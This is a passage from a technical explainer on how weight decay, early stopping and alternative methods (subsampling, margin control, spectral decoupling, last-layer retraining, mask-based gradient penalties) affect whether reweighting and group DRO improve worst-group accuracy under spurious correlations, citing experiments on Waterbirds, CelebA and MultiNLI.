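Reweighting, also called importance weighting, gives every group the same total weight. On Waterbirds, this raises the weight of the 56 images of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the total to 25%, so each of those images counts about 21 times as much.

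The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by $\exp(\nu L_g)$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\nu$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls. Group DRO is thus a kind of reweighting in which the weights change during training.

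### Fitting everything cancels the weights

If a network has zero loss on every group, its average loss, reweighted loss and worst-group loss are all zero. It is therefore optimal for all three objectives, even if it has memorised the exceptions.

The usual classification losses never reach exactly zero, but on separable data the weighted and unweighted solutions still approach the same maximum-margin classifier. A short calculation shows why. For an example with margin $m_i$ and weight $q_i$, the exponential loss is

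$$q_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i-\log q_i)}.$$

Multiplying the loss by 21 has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 21 \approx 3$. This is a large change when the margins are around 5. But without weight decay the margins keep growing, and once they reach 300 the change is only 1%.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this convergence for linear models and bounded its speed. After $t$ steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

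$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q) + M}{\gamma^*\log t},$$

where $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $p^*$ describes how much each training example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the chosen weights $q$ are from $p^*$. The weights can speed up or slow down convergence, but they don't change the destination. If the model can't separate the data, they do change it.

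### The effect fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already observed the effect in nonlinear networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, weighting the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, their influence had mostly disappeared.

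The differently weighted networks had also come to label individual test images similarly. For each of the 17 weightings, a majority vote over nine random starts decided the label of each image. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label. Among networks that had the same weighting and differed only in their random start, 78% agreed.

The effect faded in the same way when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas BERT users normally stop after three or four. Reweighting can therefore appear to work simply because training ended early.

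An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 restored part of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. In Byrd and Lipton's explanation, an L2 penalty keeps the weights from growing so large that the smallest margins dominate the loss, while dropout doesn't penalise large weights. They found the L2 penalty an awkward remedy because the effect of the class weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, an apparently unrelated setting.

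They weighted whole classes and measured the share of predictions in each class, so their experiments don't show directly what happens to a shortcut. They also found an exception to the general pattern. ResNets with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes, and those without it did not.

### Changing the weights during training does not help

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that this result also applies to group DRO in several settings, even though group DRO adjusts its weights during training.

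The argument is simplest for linear regression with more features than training examples. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the model's weights. The example weights affect only how much of each input a step adds. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable by such steps fits all the labels. Every weighting scheme that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at that solution, whether the example weights are fixed or change during training.

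Zhai and colleagues checked this on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same model weights. The researchers also proved that, for networks trained on squared error, the methods' predictions become the same as width goes to infinity. For linear classification, the methods again converge to the maximum-margin classifier, provided the example weights settle at positive values.

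Their next theorem covers a wide network trained to minimise a reweighted squared error plus an L2 penalty. If the training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of unpenalised average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. A penalty that leaves the training loss near zero therefore can't make reweighting useful. In the six-image experiment, the results of the three methods still matched at a penalty of 0.1 but differed at 10, where the training loss stayed above zero.

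The theorem shows that a worse fit to the training data is necessary for any improvement, but not that it is sufficient. It also uses a penalty on the weights' distance from their starting values instead of on their size. This difference matters for pretrained networks, because ordinary weight decay shrinks the pretrained weights too. The results for wide networks also assume that the internal features hardly change during training, which is a poor description of most networks in use.

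### The 2019 experiments

The clearest evidence that group DRO needs strong regularisation comes from experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. Their version of MultiNLI has 206,175 training examples in six groups, defined by label (entailed, neutral or contradictory) and whether negation words are present. The smallest group, entailed sentences with negation, has 1,521 examples.

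They compared average-loss training with group DRO under default regularisation, under a strong L2 penalty and with early stopping. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Average loss: worst-group training | Average loss: worst-group test | Group DRO: worst-group training | Group DRO: worst-group test | Group DRO: average test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, λ = 0.0001 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
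| Waterbirds, λ = 1.0 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, λ = 0.0001 | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, λ = 0.1 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, 1 epoch | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

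With the default penalty, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, as the theory predicts. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group test accuracy by 17 points, even though the networks trained with and without it both fitted every training image. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they describe the limit of an extremely slow process, and 300 epochs (passes over the data) did not reach it. But it shows that group DRO can have an effect in real training runs even with the default penalty.

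The strong penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 8 points on Waterbirds and 46 points on CelebA, and lowered its average accuracy by about one point. Under average-loss training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ rose ten-thousandfold, but the shrinkage per step, which depends on $\eta\lambda$, rose only a hundredfold. Sagawa and colleagues had to choose a new learning rate for each penalty because L2 penalties interact with batch normalisation, and on Waterbirds they lowered it from 0.001 to 0.00001. Over 300 epochs, the strong penalty alone would reduce a weight to between a tenth and a third of its starting size, while the default would remove only one or two per cent.

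Early stopping reversed the results in the same way. After a single epoch, only 38 steps on Waterbirds, group DRO did slightly better on the worst group than it had with a strong penalty, while average-loss training did worse than it had with any penalty. So the benefit doesn't depend on small weights as such. Both treatments keep the network from fitting every training example.

### BERT on MultiNLI

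Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and BERT's worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than it was without a penalty. Stopping training after three epochs did raise worst-group accuracy, from 66.4% to 77.7%.

The stronger penalties in the range were probably large enough to have a substantial effect. BERT's optimiser was AdamW, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.00002. If the penalty was AdamW's own weight decay and training lasted 20 epochs, a strength of 0.01 would shrink a weight by only about 1%, but a strength of 1 would shrink it to roughly a quarter of its original size.

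One possible explanation is that decay towards zero damages what BERT learned in pretraining about as quickly as it prevents memorising, whereas early stopping leaves the weights close to their pretrained values. Sagawa and colleagues don't test this, and AdamW's different treatment of large weights could also be responsible. Either way, the MultiNLI result is evidence that group DRO needs some form of regularisation, and that weight decay isn't always the right choice.

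### Small groups still generalise worse

Even the successful networks had a larger gap between training and test accuracy on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, with group DRO and the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. If the smallest group also had the lowest test accuracy, the network had still fitted all 56 of that group's training images, so the penalty hadn't eliminated memorising.

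Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. Group DRO then keeps training on the small group after its training loss has fallen below the others. With the strong penalty still in place, worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

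They also compared group DRO with reweighting, in which they sampled every group equally often. For each method, they chose the penalty and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Average loss | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

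On the image datasets, reweighting alone gave most of the gain over average-loss training. On MultiNLI, equal weights overemphasised one rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct this during training.

### Why the same penalty has opposite effects

Strong weight decay increases the penalty for using either feature and for memorising examples, so it is not obvious why it should favour the core feature under one objective and the shortcut under the other. A variant of the earlier worked example shows why.

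Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, of which 50 are exceptions. The core feature has scale 1, the spurious feature has scale 2, and each example has private noise of squared length $D = 1000$. The loss is half the squared error, because that gives an exact answer. Let $q_i$ be the share of example $i$ in the training objective, and let $r_i$ be the error that the two features leave on it. The model can reduce this error by memorising, and it will do so until further memorising would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Working out that optimum for each example leaves an objective for the two feature weights alone:

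$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\,1/q_i + D/\lambda\,} + \frac\lambda2\left(w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2\right).$$

The factor $1/(1/q_i + D/\lambda)$ is the influence of example $i$ on the choice of features. When $\lambda$ is small, $D/\lambda$ is so large that $q_i$ hardly matters, and every example has nearly the same influence whatever the objective. When $\lambda$ is large, the influence approaches $q_i$.

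Now give the exceptions as a group the same total weight as the matching examples. Then $1/q_i$ is 100 for an exception and 1,900 for a matching example. At $\lambda = 0.01$, $D/\lambda$ is 100,000, and an exception has only 1.02 times the influence of a matching example. At $\lambda = 30$, it has 14.5 times the influence. The resulting margins are:

| Penalty strength λ | Average loss: training exception | Average loss: new exception | Reweighting: training exception | Reweighting: new exception |
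|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.27 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.89 | −0.17 |
| 30 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

With the weak penalty, both objectives produce a model that relies on the same shortcut and memorises the exceptions. The strong penalty prevents the model from memorising the exceptions completely, so some error remains on them. Average-loss training gives this error little weight, and the model misclassifies even the exceptions in the training set. Reweighting gives it half of the total weight, and the model reduces it by shifting from the spurious feature to the core feature. The sign for new exceptions changes just below $\lambda = 10$.

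As shown earlier, a very strong penalty makes each weight proportional to its feature's covariance with the label. In the reweighted data, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time and disagrees half the time, so its covariance with the label is zero, and so is its weight. Reweighting doesn't change the core feature's covariance, so this result also implies that the model uses the core feature rather than the shortcut.

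Group DRO behaves similarly in this model. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. They give a counterexample showing that this can fail when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

The linear model explains the direction of the effect but not its size. Its margin on new exceptions is barely positive at $\lambda = 30$, because a penalty that strong shrinks all the outputs. The ResNet50, by contrast, classified most new exceptions correctly. A real network presumably has ways of recognising birds that need smaller weights, relative to memorising, than the core feature does in this example.

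### The same pattern without batch normalisation

In the ResNet50 experiments, the penalty changed together with the learning rate, and batch normalisation makes the effects of both harder to interpret. An appendix to the 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues contains a cleaner test. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 random combinations of features, separately for Waterbirds and their synthetic data, and varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to 100. The trained part of these models has no normalisation layers.

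Average-loss training had a high worst-group error at every penalty strength. Reweighting worked best with a penalty strong enough that the model no longer fitted all the training data. But average error was lowest with almost no penalty, so people who tune weight decay for average accuracy will tend to choose a value at which reweighting helps little.

The penalty hardly affected models that were too small to fit the training data. It helped large models, but they sometimes still did worse than small ones. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a small model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data. At $\lambda = 10$, large models did better than small ones on Waterbirds and the synthetic data.

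### Regularisation as a way to make training behaviour carry over

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account that doesn't mention features. An objective such as group DRO can control a model's behaviour only on the training data. It helps at test time if that behaviour carries over, but ordinary generalisation guarantees this only for the average loss.

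Kulynych and colleagues use a stronger property, distributional generalisation. A training procedure has it to degree $\delta$ if, for every function $\phi$ of an example and the trained model with values between 0 and 1, the expected value of $\phi$ on training examples is within $\delta$ of its expected value on new ones. For instance, $\phi$ can be the error on one group. If $\delta$ is small, a network can't be accurate on the training exceptions and fail on new ones, unless the group is so small that it barely affects the average. A group with 1.2% of the data could have an 80-point gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones, yet change the overall average by only about one point, so they prove a separate result for small groups.

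One way to guarantee the property is to limit how much any single example can affect the trained model, since a model can't memorise an example whose removal would hardly change it. Differential privacy is such a limit, with a parameter $\epsilon$ that is smaller when the limit is tighter. In its simplest form, it guarantees

$$\delta \le \frac{e^\epsilon-1}{e^\epsilon+1}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound is 0.05, but at $\epsilon = 2$ it is 0.76, so it is not very informative for the looser settings that are common in practice. In the CelebA experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group did grow as the limit was loosened.

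Weight decay comes with no such guarantee, but the 2019 results fit the account. On CelebA, the strong penalty cut the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group from 59 points to 7 under group DRO, and from 59 to 3 under average-loss training. With the penalty, both accuracies were high under group DRO and low under average-loss training.

This account is broader than the norm comparison because it also covers early stopping and other regularisers. But it is less specific about shortcuts, since it can't predict whether a network will fit the exceptions by using the core feature or fail to fit them.

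### Evidence since 2019

Later work still treated strong regularisation as part of group DRO. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) lists the need for it as a drawback of the method, which can otherwise overfit small groups. According to Kulynych and colleagues, the best methods for worst-group accuracy at the time combined an L2 penalty with early stopping.

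Their own CelebA experiments support the practice. Without regularisation, sampling the groups equally had little effect on test accuracy for blond men. When they tuned the L2 penalty and the stopping time, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 82.4%, and weighting the loss instead gave 89.0%. Because they tuned both settings together, these figures don't show how much the penalty alone contributed.

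Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, questioned the need for group DRO more than the need for regularisation. They found that balancing classes or groups, by reweighting or discarding data, matched more elaborate methods without adding settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than during training. The strength of weight decay is one of the settings decided by that choice. Kulynych and colleagues report group DRO scores from this work, again with an L2 penalty, of 86.9% on CelebA and 78.0% on MultiNLI, almost the same as in 2019.

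Choosing the strength of weight decay by worst-group accuracy is harder outside benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

Regularisation has a second use when the training examples have no group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a method that trains a regularised network on the average loss, then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network fitted every example, there would be no errors to reweight. A strongly penalised network misclassifies many of the exceptions, which is a fault in a final model but is useful here because it identifies examples for the second network to weight more heavily. Training the second network then involves the usual problem of reweighting.

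*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests a different family of methods, which steer image classifiers with masks that mark irrelevant parts of an image. On DecoyDERM, a dataset with spurious features, the experiments varied the weight decay and the share of training images that had masks. For four of the methods, worst-group accuracy didn't change with the share of masks, and the paper attributes these methods' independence from spurious features mainly to weight decay. For another method, weight decay made no difference, and accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks. The paper ranks weight decay and the strength of the guidance among the most critical settings on complex datasets.

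That is evidence that weight decay still matters for worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't test group DRO. Few studies seem to have directly compared weak and strong penalties under group DRO for newer pretrained vision and language models. The theory gives some reason to think these models may not need a strong penalty. Reweighting loses its effect only when a model fits nearly all its training data and training continues long afterwards, and fine-tuning often stops after a few epochs. In the theorem of Zhai and colleagues for linear regression, the final solution also depends on the model's starting weights, so better pretraining could improve worst-group accuracy even with no penalty. The MultiNLI experiment, where three epochs of fine-tuning worked and weight decay didn't, may be a better guide to such models than the ResNet50 results.

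## What can replace strong weight decay?

Strong weight decay makes reweighting and group DRO work by keeping the network from fitting every training example. But it also increases the penalty for using the core feature, and it did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Early stopping is one replacement. Others change the training data, the loss, the last layer, or which inputs are penalized.

### Removing most of the matching examples

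Subsampling randomly discards training examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, then minimises the ordinary average loss on the rest. On CelebA this keeps 1,387 images per group, which together make up 3.4% of the training set. On Waterbirds it keeps 56 images per group, or 224 in total.

Subsampling changes which solution has the smaller norm. In the earlier example, 5% of the 100,000 training examples were exceptions to the shortcut, and the core feature failed on 10%. The shortcut solution needed a squared norm of about 20 to memorise its 5,000 exceptions, and the core solution needed 41, mostly to memorise its 10,000 failures. Subsampling leaves 5,000 exceptions and 5,000 matching examples. The shortcut solution still needs about 20, but the core feature now fails on only 1,000 examples, so the core solution needs 5. Reweighting would have left both figures unchanged,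 because the model would still have to fit all 100,000 examples.

If the core feature predicts every label correctly, there are no failures to remove, but balancing the training set still helps. Suppose the core feature has scale 1, the spurious feature has scale 10, and the training set contains 20 exceptions and 20 matching examples. Any weight on the spurious feature would raise the margins of one half and lower those of the other half by the same amount, so the minimum-norm solution gives it no weight. The model then classifies new exceptions correctly, but with a margin of only 0.04. The dataset is so small that memorising all 40 examples needs a squared norm of only 0.04, against 1 for using the core feature, so the model fits the training set almost entirely by memorising and learns little of the core feature.

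In their 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling was worthwhile even though it discards data. A large network trained on a subsample of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Enlarging the network lowered the worst-group error under subsampling and raised it under reweighting. Subsampling did raise the average error, which was only 4.6% for a large network trained on all the data with the average loss.

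Like reweighting, subsampling needs a group label for every training example, but it needs much less tuning of weight decay. In the logistic regression test by Sagawa and colleagues described earlier, subsampled models had a reasonable worst-group error at most penalty strengths, while reweighted models needed a strong penalty to achieve this.

### Penalising margins that are too large

The usual classification losses keep falling as margins grow, so a network can lower its loss by becoming more confident on examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly. Puli and colleagues propose losses that start to rise again once the margin passes a threshold, an approach they call margin control. One of them, $\sigma$-stitch, reflects the margin $m$ at a threshold $u$:

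$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-m}) & \text{if } m\le u,\\[2pt] \log(1+e^{-(2u-m)}) & \text{if } m>u.\end{cases}$$

The loss is lowest when every example has a margin of $u$. With $u=1$, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of $-1$. A network that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on matching examples than on exceptions, so pushing all margins towards the same value discourages this reliance.

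Their Theorem 2 makes this precise for the linear data described earlier, where the inputs are a spurious feature of scale $B$, a perfect core feature and $d-2$ noise inputs. Suppose there are more training examples than inputs, and a linear classifier gives every example the same margin $b>0$. Then, with probability 1, its weights are

$$w_{\text{sp}}=0,\qquad w_{\text{core}}=b,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=0.$$

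In the proof, each example's margin is $w_{\text{core}} \pm Bw_{\text{sp}}$ plus a contribution from the noise, with a plus sign for matching examples and a minus sign for exceptions. If $w_{\text{sp}}$ is not zero, the noise must contribute one fixed amount to every matching example and a different fixed amount to every exception. This almost never happens with random noise when there are fewer noise weights than examples. The noise contribution must therefore be zero for every example, and $w_{\text{core}}+Bw_{\text{sp}}$ and $w_{\text{core}}-Bw_{\text{sp}}$ must both equal $b$.

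The condition on the number of inputs is essential. In the earlier worked example, the shortcut solution memorises the exceptions and gives every training example a uniform margin of exactly 1, yet it still fails on new exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform margins no longer determine a unique solution in an overparameterised model, so something else has to determine which solution training reaches. All the networks in their benchmark experiments were overparameterised and trained with weight decay.

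The theorem applies to the linear experiment with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs. In that experiment, ordinary training stayed below 40% test accuracy, while margin control reached 100% within 5,000 passes over the data. Part of the gain may come from faster convergence, since the margin control losses have a finite optimum.

Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on the two image datasets and BERT on CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. They chose settings in two ways: by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, or by accuracy averaged over the classes, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. It includes spectral decoupling, an older method that penalises the square of the output and also discourages large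 margins.

| | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CivilComments, group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

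The advantage of margin control is largest without group labels. In that setting, Just Train Twice did worse than average-loss training on two of the three datasets. Margin control does not match group DRO on the two image datasets, but group DRO uses group labels in training. On CelebA, wrong labels may account for some of the remaining errors. When Puli and colleagues trained with margin control on about 5,000 CelebA images in groups of equal size, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%, and many of the misclassified images showed blond people labeled "not blond".

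In Puli and colleagues' experiments, average-loss training did much better on CelebA than the 41.1% it reached in 2019, which they attribute to the choice of learning rate and weight decay. Their best average-loss network used large values of both and beat another combination by 20 percentage points. Its loss was about 0.4 on both matching examples and exceptions, which would correspond to a margin of about 0.7 if all the margins were equal. They argue that large values make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing and so has an effect similar to margin control.

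They also compared eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. Average-loss training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of them, whereas every margin-control method exceeded 70% with all eight. Weight decay therefore needs less careful tuning with these methods. But they used group labels to choose each method's own settings for every combination, so some of the tuning has moved from weight decay to those settings. The settings include separate temperatures or target outputs for each class because the classes are unequal in size.

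### Penalising outputs instead of weights

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) introduced spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation*. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs $\hat y_i$:

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2.$$

Under weight decay, the penalty for using a spurious feature of scale 10 is a hundredth of the penalty for using a core feature of scale 1 to produce the same output. Under spectral decoupling, the penalty depends only on the output, so it is the same for both features.

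The method addresses a problem that the paper calls gradient starvation. With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights with a strength of

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $m_i=y_i\hat y_i$ is its margin. As in the XOR example, a strong feature that gives most examples a large margin leaves little signal for learning a weaker one. The paper proves a version of this for wide networks that behave like linear models, under the logistic loss with a small weight-decay term. If two features overlap slightly across the training examples, making the stronger one stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. So weight decay does not prevent starvation in this setting.

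The conditions for the optimum show how the two penalties differ. Let $K_{ij}$ measure how similar examples $i$ and $j$ are to the network, as in the neural tangent kernel. With weight decay, the margins at the optimum satisfy

$$m_i=\frac1\lambda\sum_j y_iy_jK_{ij}\,\alpha_j.$$

An example therefore gets part of its margin from every similar example with the same label. Photographs of waterbirds on water support each other through the background, and a waterbird on land gets no such help. With spectral decoupling, the condition is

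$$m_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda},$$

provided the network can produce any combination of outputs on the training set. The other examples have dropped out. Every example now satisfies the same equation, so they all end with the same margin, and in this setting spectral decoupling is a form of margin control.

The output penalty also has the same weakness. It depends only on the outputs, so it is equal for a core solution and a shortcut with memorised exceptions if both produce the same outputs on the training data. Which one the model learns then depends on the path of training. In a linear model with weights that start at zero, gradient descent ends at the smallest weights that produce those outputs, and these can again favour the shortcut. The 2026 analysis by Lim and colleagues described earlier also found that an output penalty can leave a shortcut in place.

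Puli and colleagues object to the original explanation on different grounds. The gradient starvation theorem assumes that training examples are almost perpendicular to each other. In their linear data, a spurious feature of scale 10 contributes 100 to the inner product of any two examples that share a background, so the assumption fails badly and the theorem does not apply. Spectral decoupling still reached 100% test accuracy on that data, which uniform margins can explain.

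Pezeshki and colleagues tested weight decay on a toy task with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. They shifted the classes slightly apart, so that a straight boundary could just separate them using the horizontal position alone. A two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned to ignore the vertical position. Spectral decoupling led it to learn a curved boundary that used both positions, but weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not. Because the horizontal position separates every point and neither position is spurious, the result shows that weight decay can fail to make a network learn a second useful feature, not that it fails to remove a shortcut.

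Their Colored MNIST experiment does include a spurious feature. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label on 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but on only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with average-loss training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The first two methods used no weight decay.

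The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On coloured images with no digit, both networks scored 9.4% because they followed the misleading colour. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident in its colour-based predictions, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test distribution and switched the penalty on only after 450 steps. They describe the result as a probe of how far the method can control which features a network learns.

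On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, compared with 87.8% for group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version pulled the outputs towards a target other than zero, with a separate target and penalty strength for each of the two classes, so there are four settings to tune. The method needs no group labels for training, but in the later comparison by Puli and colleagues, its CelebA accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.3% when they chose the settings without group labels.

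### Retraining only the last layer

A network that predicts from the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson use this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train a network normally, freeze every layer except the last, and fit a new logistic regression to the frozen features using a small group-balanced dataset.

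Their logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which can set a weight to exactly zero. In the balanced data, a channel that carries only the background has no correlation with the label, so the penalty removes it. The penalty also limits memorising. A ResNet50 passes 2,048 channels to its last layer, and a balanced Waterbirds subsample has only 224 images, so an unpenalised classifier could easily fit every image through irrelevant channels. In a sample of that size, an irrelevant channel typically has a chance correlation with the label of about $1/\sqrt{224}\approx 0.07$, and a penalty above that level gives most such channels no weight.

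The background information stays in the lower layers. The new classifier only stops using it, and another classifier trained on the same features could recover it. Some channels may also respond to both bird and background. If one channel equals the bird feature plus the background feature and another equals the background alone, weights of 1 and $-1$ isolate the bird. These weights have an L1 norm of 2, compared with 1 for a channel that carries only the bird, so the L1 penalty can keep the classifier from cancelling the background completely.

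Retraining needs group labels only for the small balanced set and for choosing the penalty strength. It replaces a penalty on the whole network with one on a few thousand weights, which takes much less compute to tune because the lower layers need no further training. But the weight decay used in the first stage still matters, because retraining can use a core feature only if the frozen layers represent it.

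### Penalising the use of marked regions

If someone can mark the irrelevant part of each image, training can penalise the use of that part and leave the rest alone. The oldest method of this kind, *right for the right reasons* (RRR), dates from 2017. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* gives its loss for one example as

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\|^2+\beta\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

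where the mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 on relevant ones, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\theta$ holds all the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so the second term is an L2 penalty on the masked weights only. The masked weights have a penalty of $\beta+\lambda$ and the others a penalty of $\beta$. In the earlier example with 20 exceptions, the shortcut had a squared norm of $0.01+0.08$, against 1 for the core solution. If the mask covers the spurious feature but not the noise, the 0.01 grows by a factor of $(\beta+\lambda)/\beta$. The shortcut has a larger penalty than the core solution once that factor exceeds 92. Since the factor depends on the ratio of the two penalties, strengthening the ordinary weight decay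 weakens the effect of the mask.

In a deep network, the gradient can be small at the training image and large nearby, so a small gradient does not guarantee that the network ignores the region. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* therefore penalises the largest gradient that any small change to the masked pixels can produce:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

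Computing this maximum exactly is intractable for large networks. Two versions of the method search for a bad change, Rand-R⁴ by random sampling and Adv-R⁴ by following gradients, and may miss the worst one. A third, Cert-R⁴, computes an upper limit on the maximum by tracking the range of values each unit can take.

The experiments use four datasets. DecoyMNIST (digits) and DecoyDERM (skin images) have artificial coloured or grey patches. The other two have natural shortcuts. In ISIC, about half the photographs of benign skin lesions contain coloured patches, and in a set of plant images, the background reveals the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

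| | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, no penalty | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Cert-R⁴ | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The baseline had no weight decay but RRR did, so the masks alone don't explain the gap between the first two rows. The paper's 2025 ablation suggests that weight decay accounts for much of the gap on DecoyMNIST. Four methods, including Adv-R⁴, lost accuracy as the weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but not as fewer images had masks. Cert-R⁴ needed some masks but no weight decay.

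Weight decay remained critical on the harder DecoyDERM, where most methods also did slightly worse with fewer masks. According to the paper, the weight-decay term in a large network can far exceed the mask term, leaving the masks with almost no effect on training. The paper also attributes RRR's benefit from weight decay to smaller weights, which keep the gradient from changing sharply between nearby images but make the core feature harder to learn.

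Cert-R⁴ avoids tuning weight decay on DecoyMNIST but is sensitive to the architecture, and its accuracy dropped rapidly when the researchers changed the number of layers. These methods don't need group labels to compute the penalty, but they do need masks, which are often costly to obtain. Masking 20% of the images can be enough for the new methods. The accuracy of the masks matters more than how many images have them, and masks that were too large did the most harm because the penalty then also applied to the core feature. Masks also cover only the shortcuts people have noticed, and a network that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

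## Can weight decay remove a solution the network has already learned?

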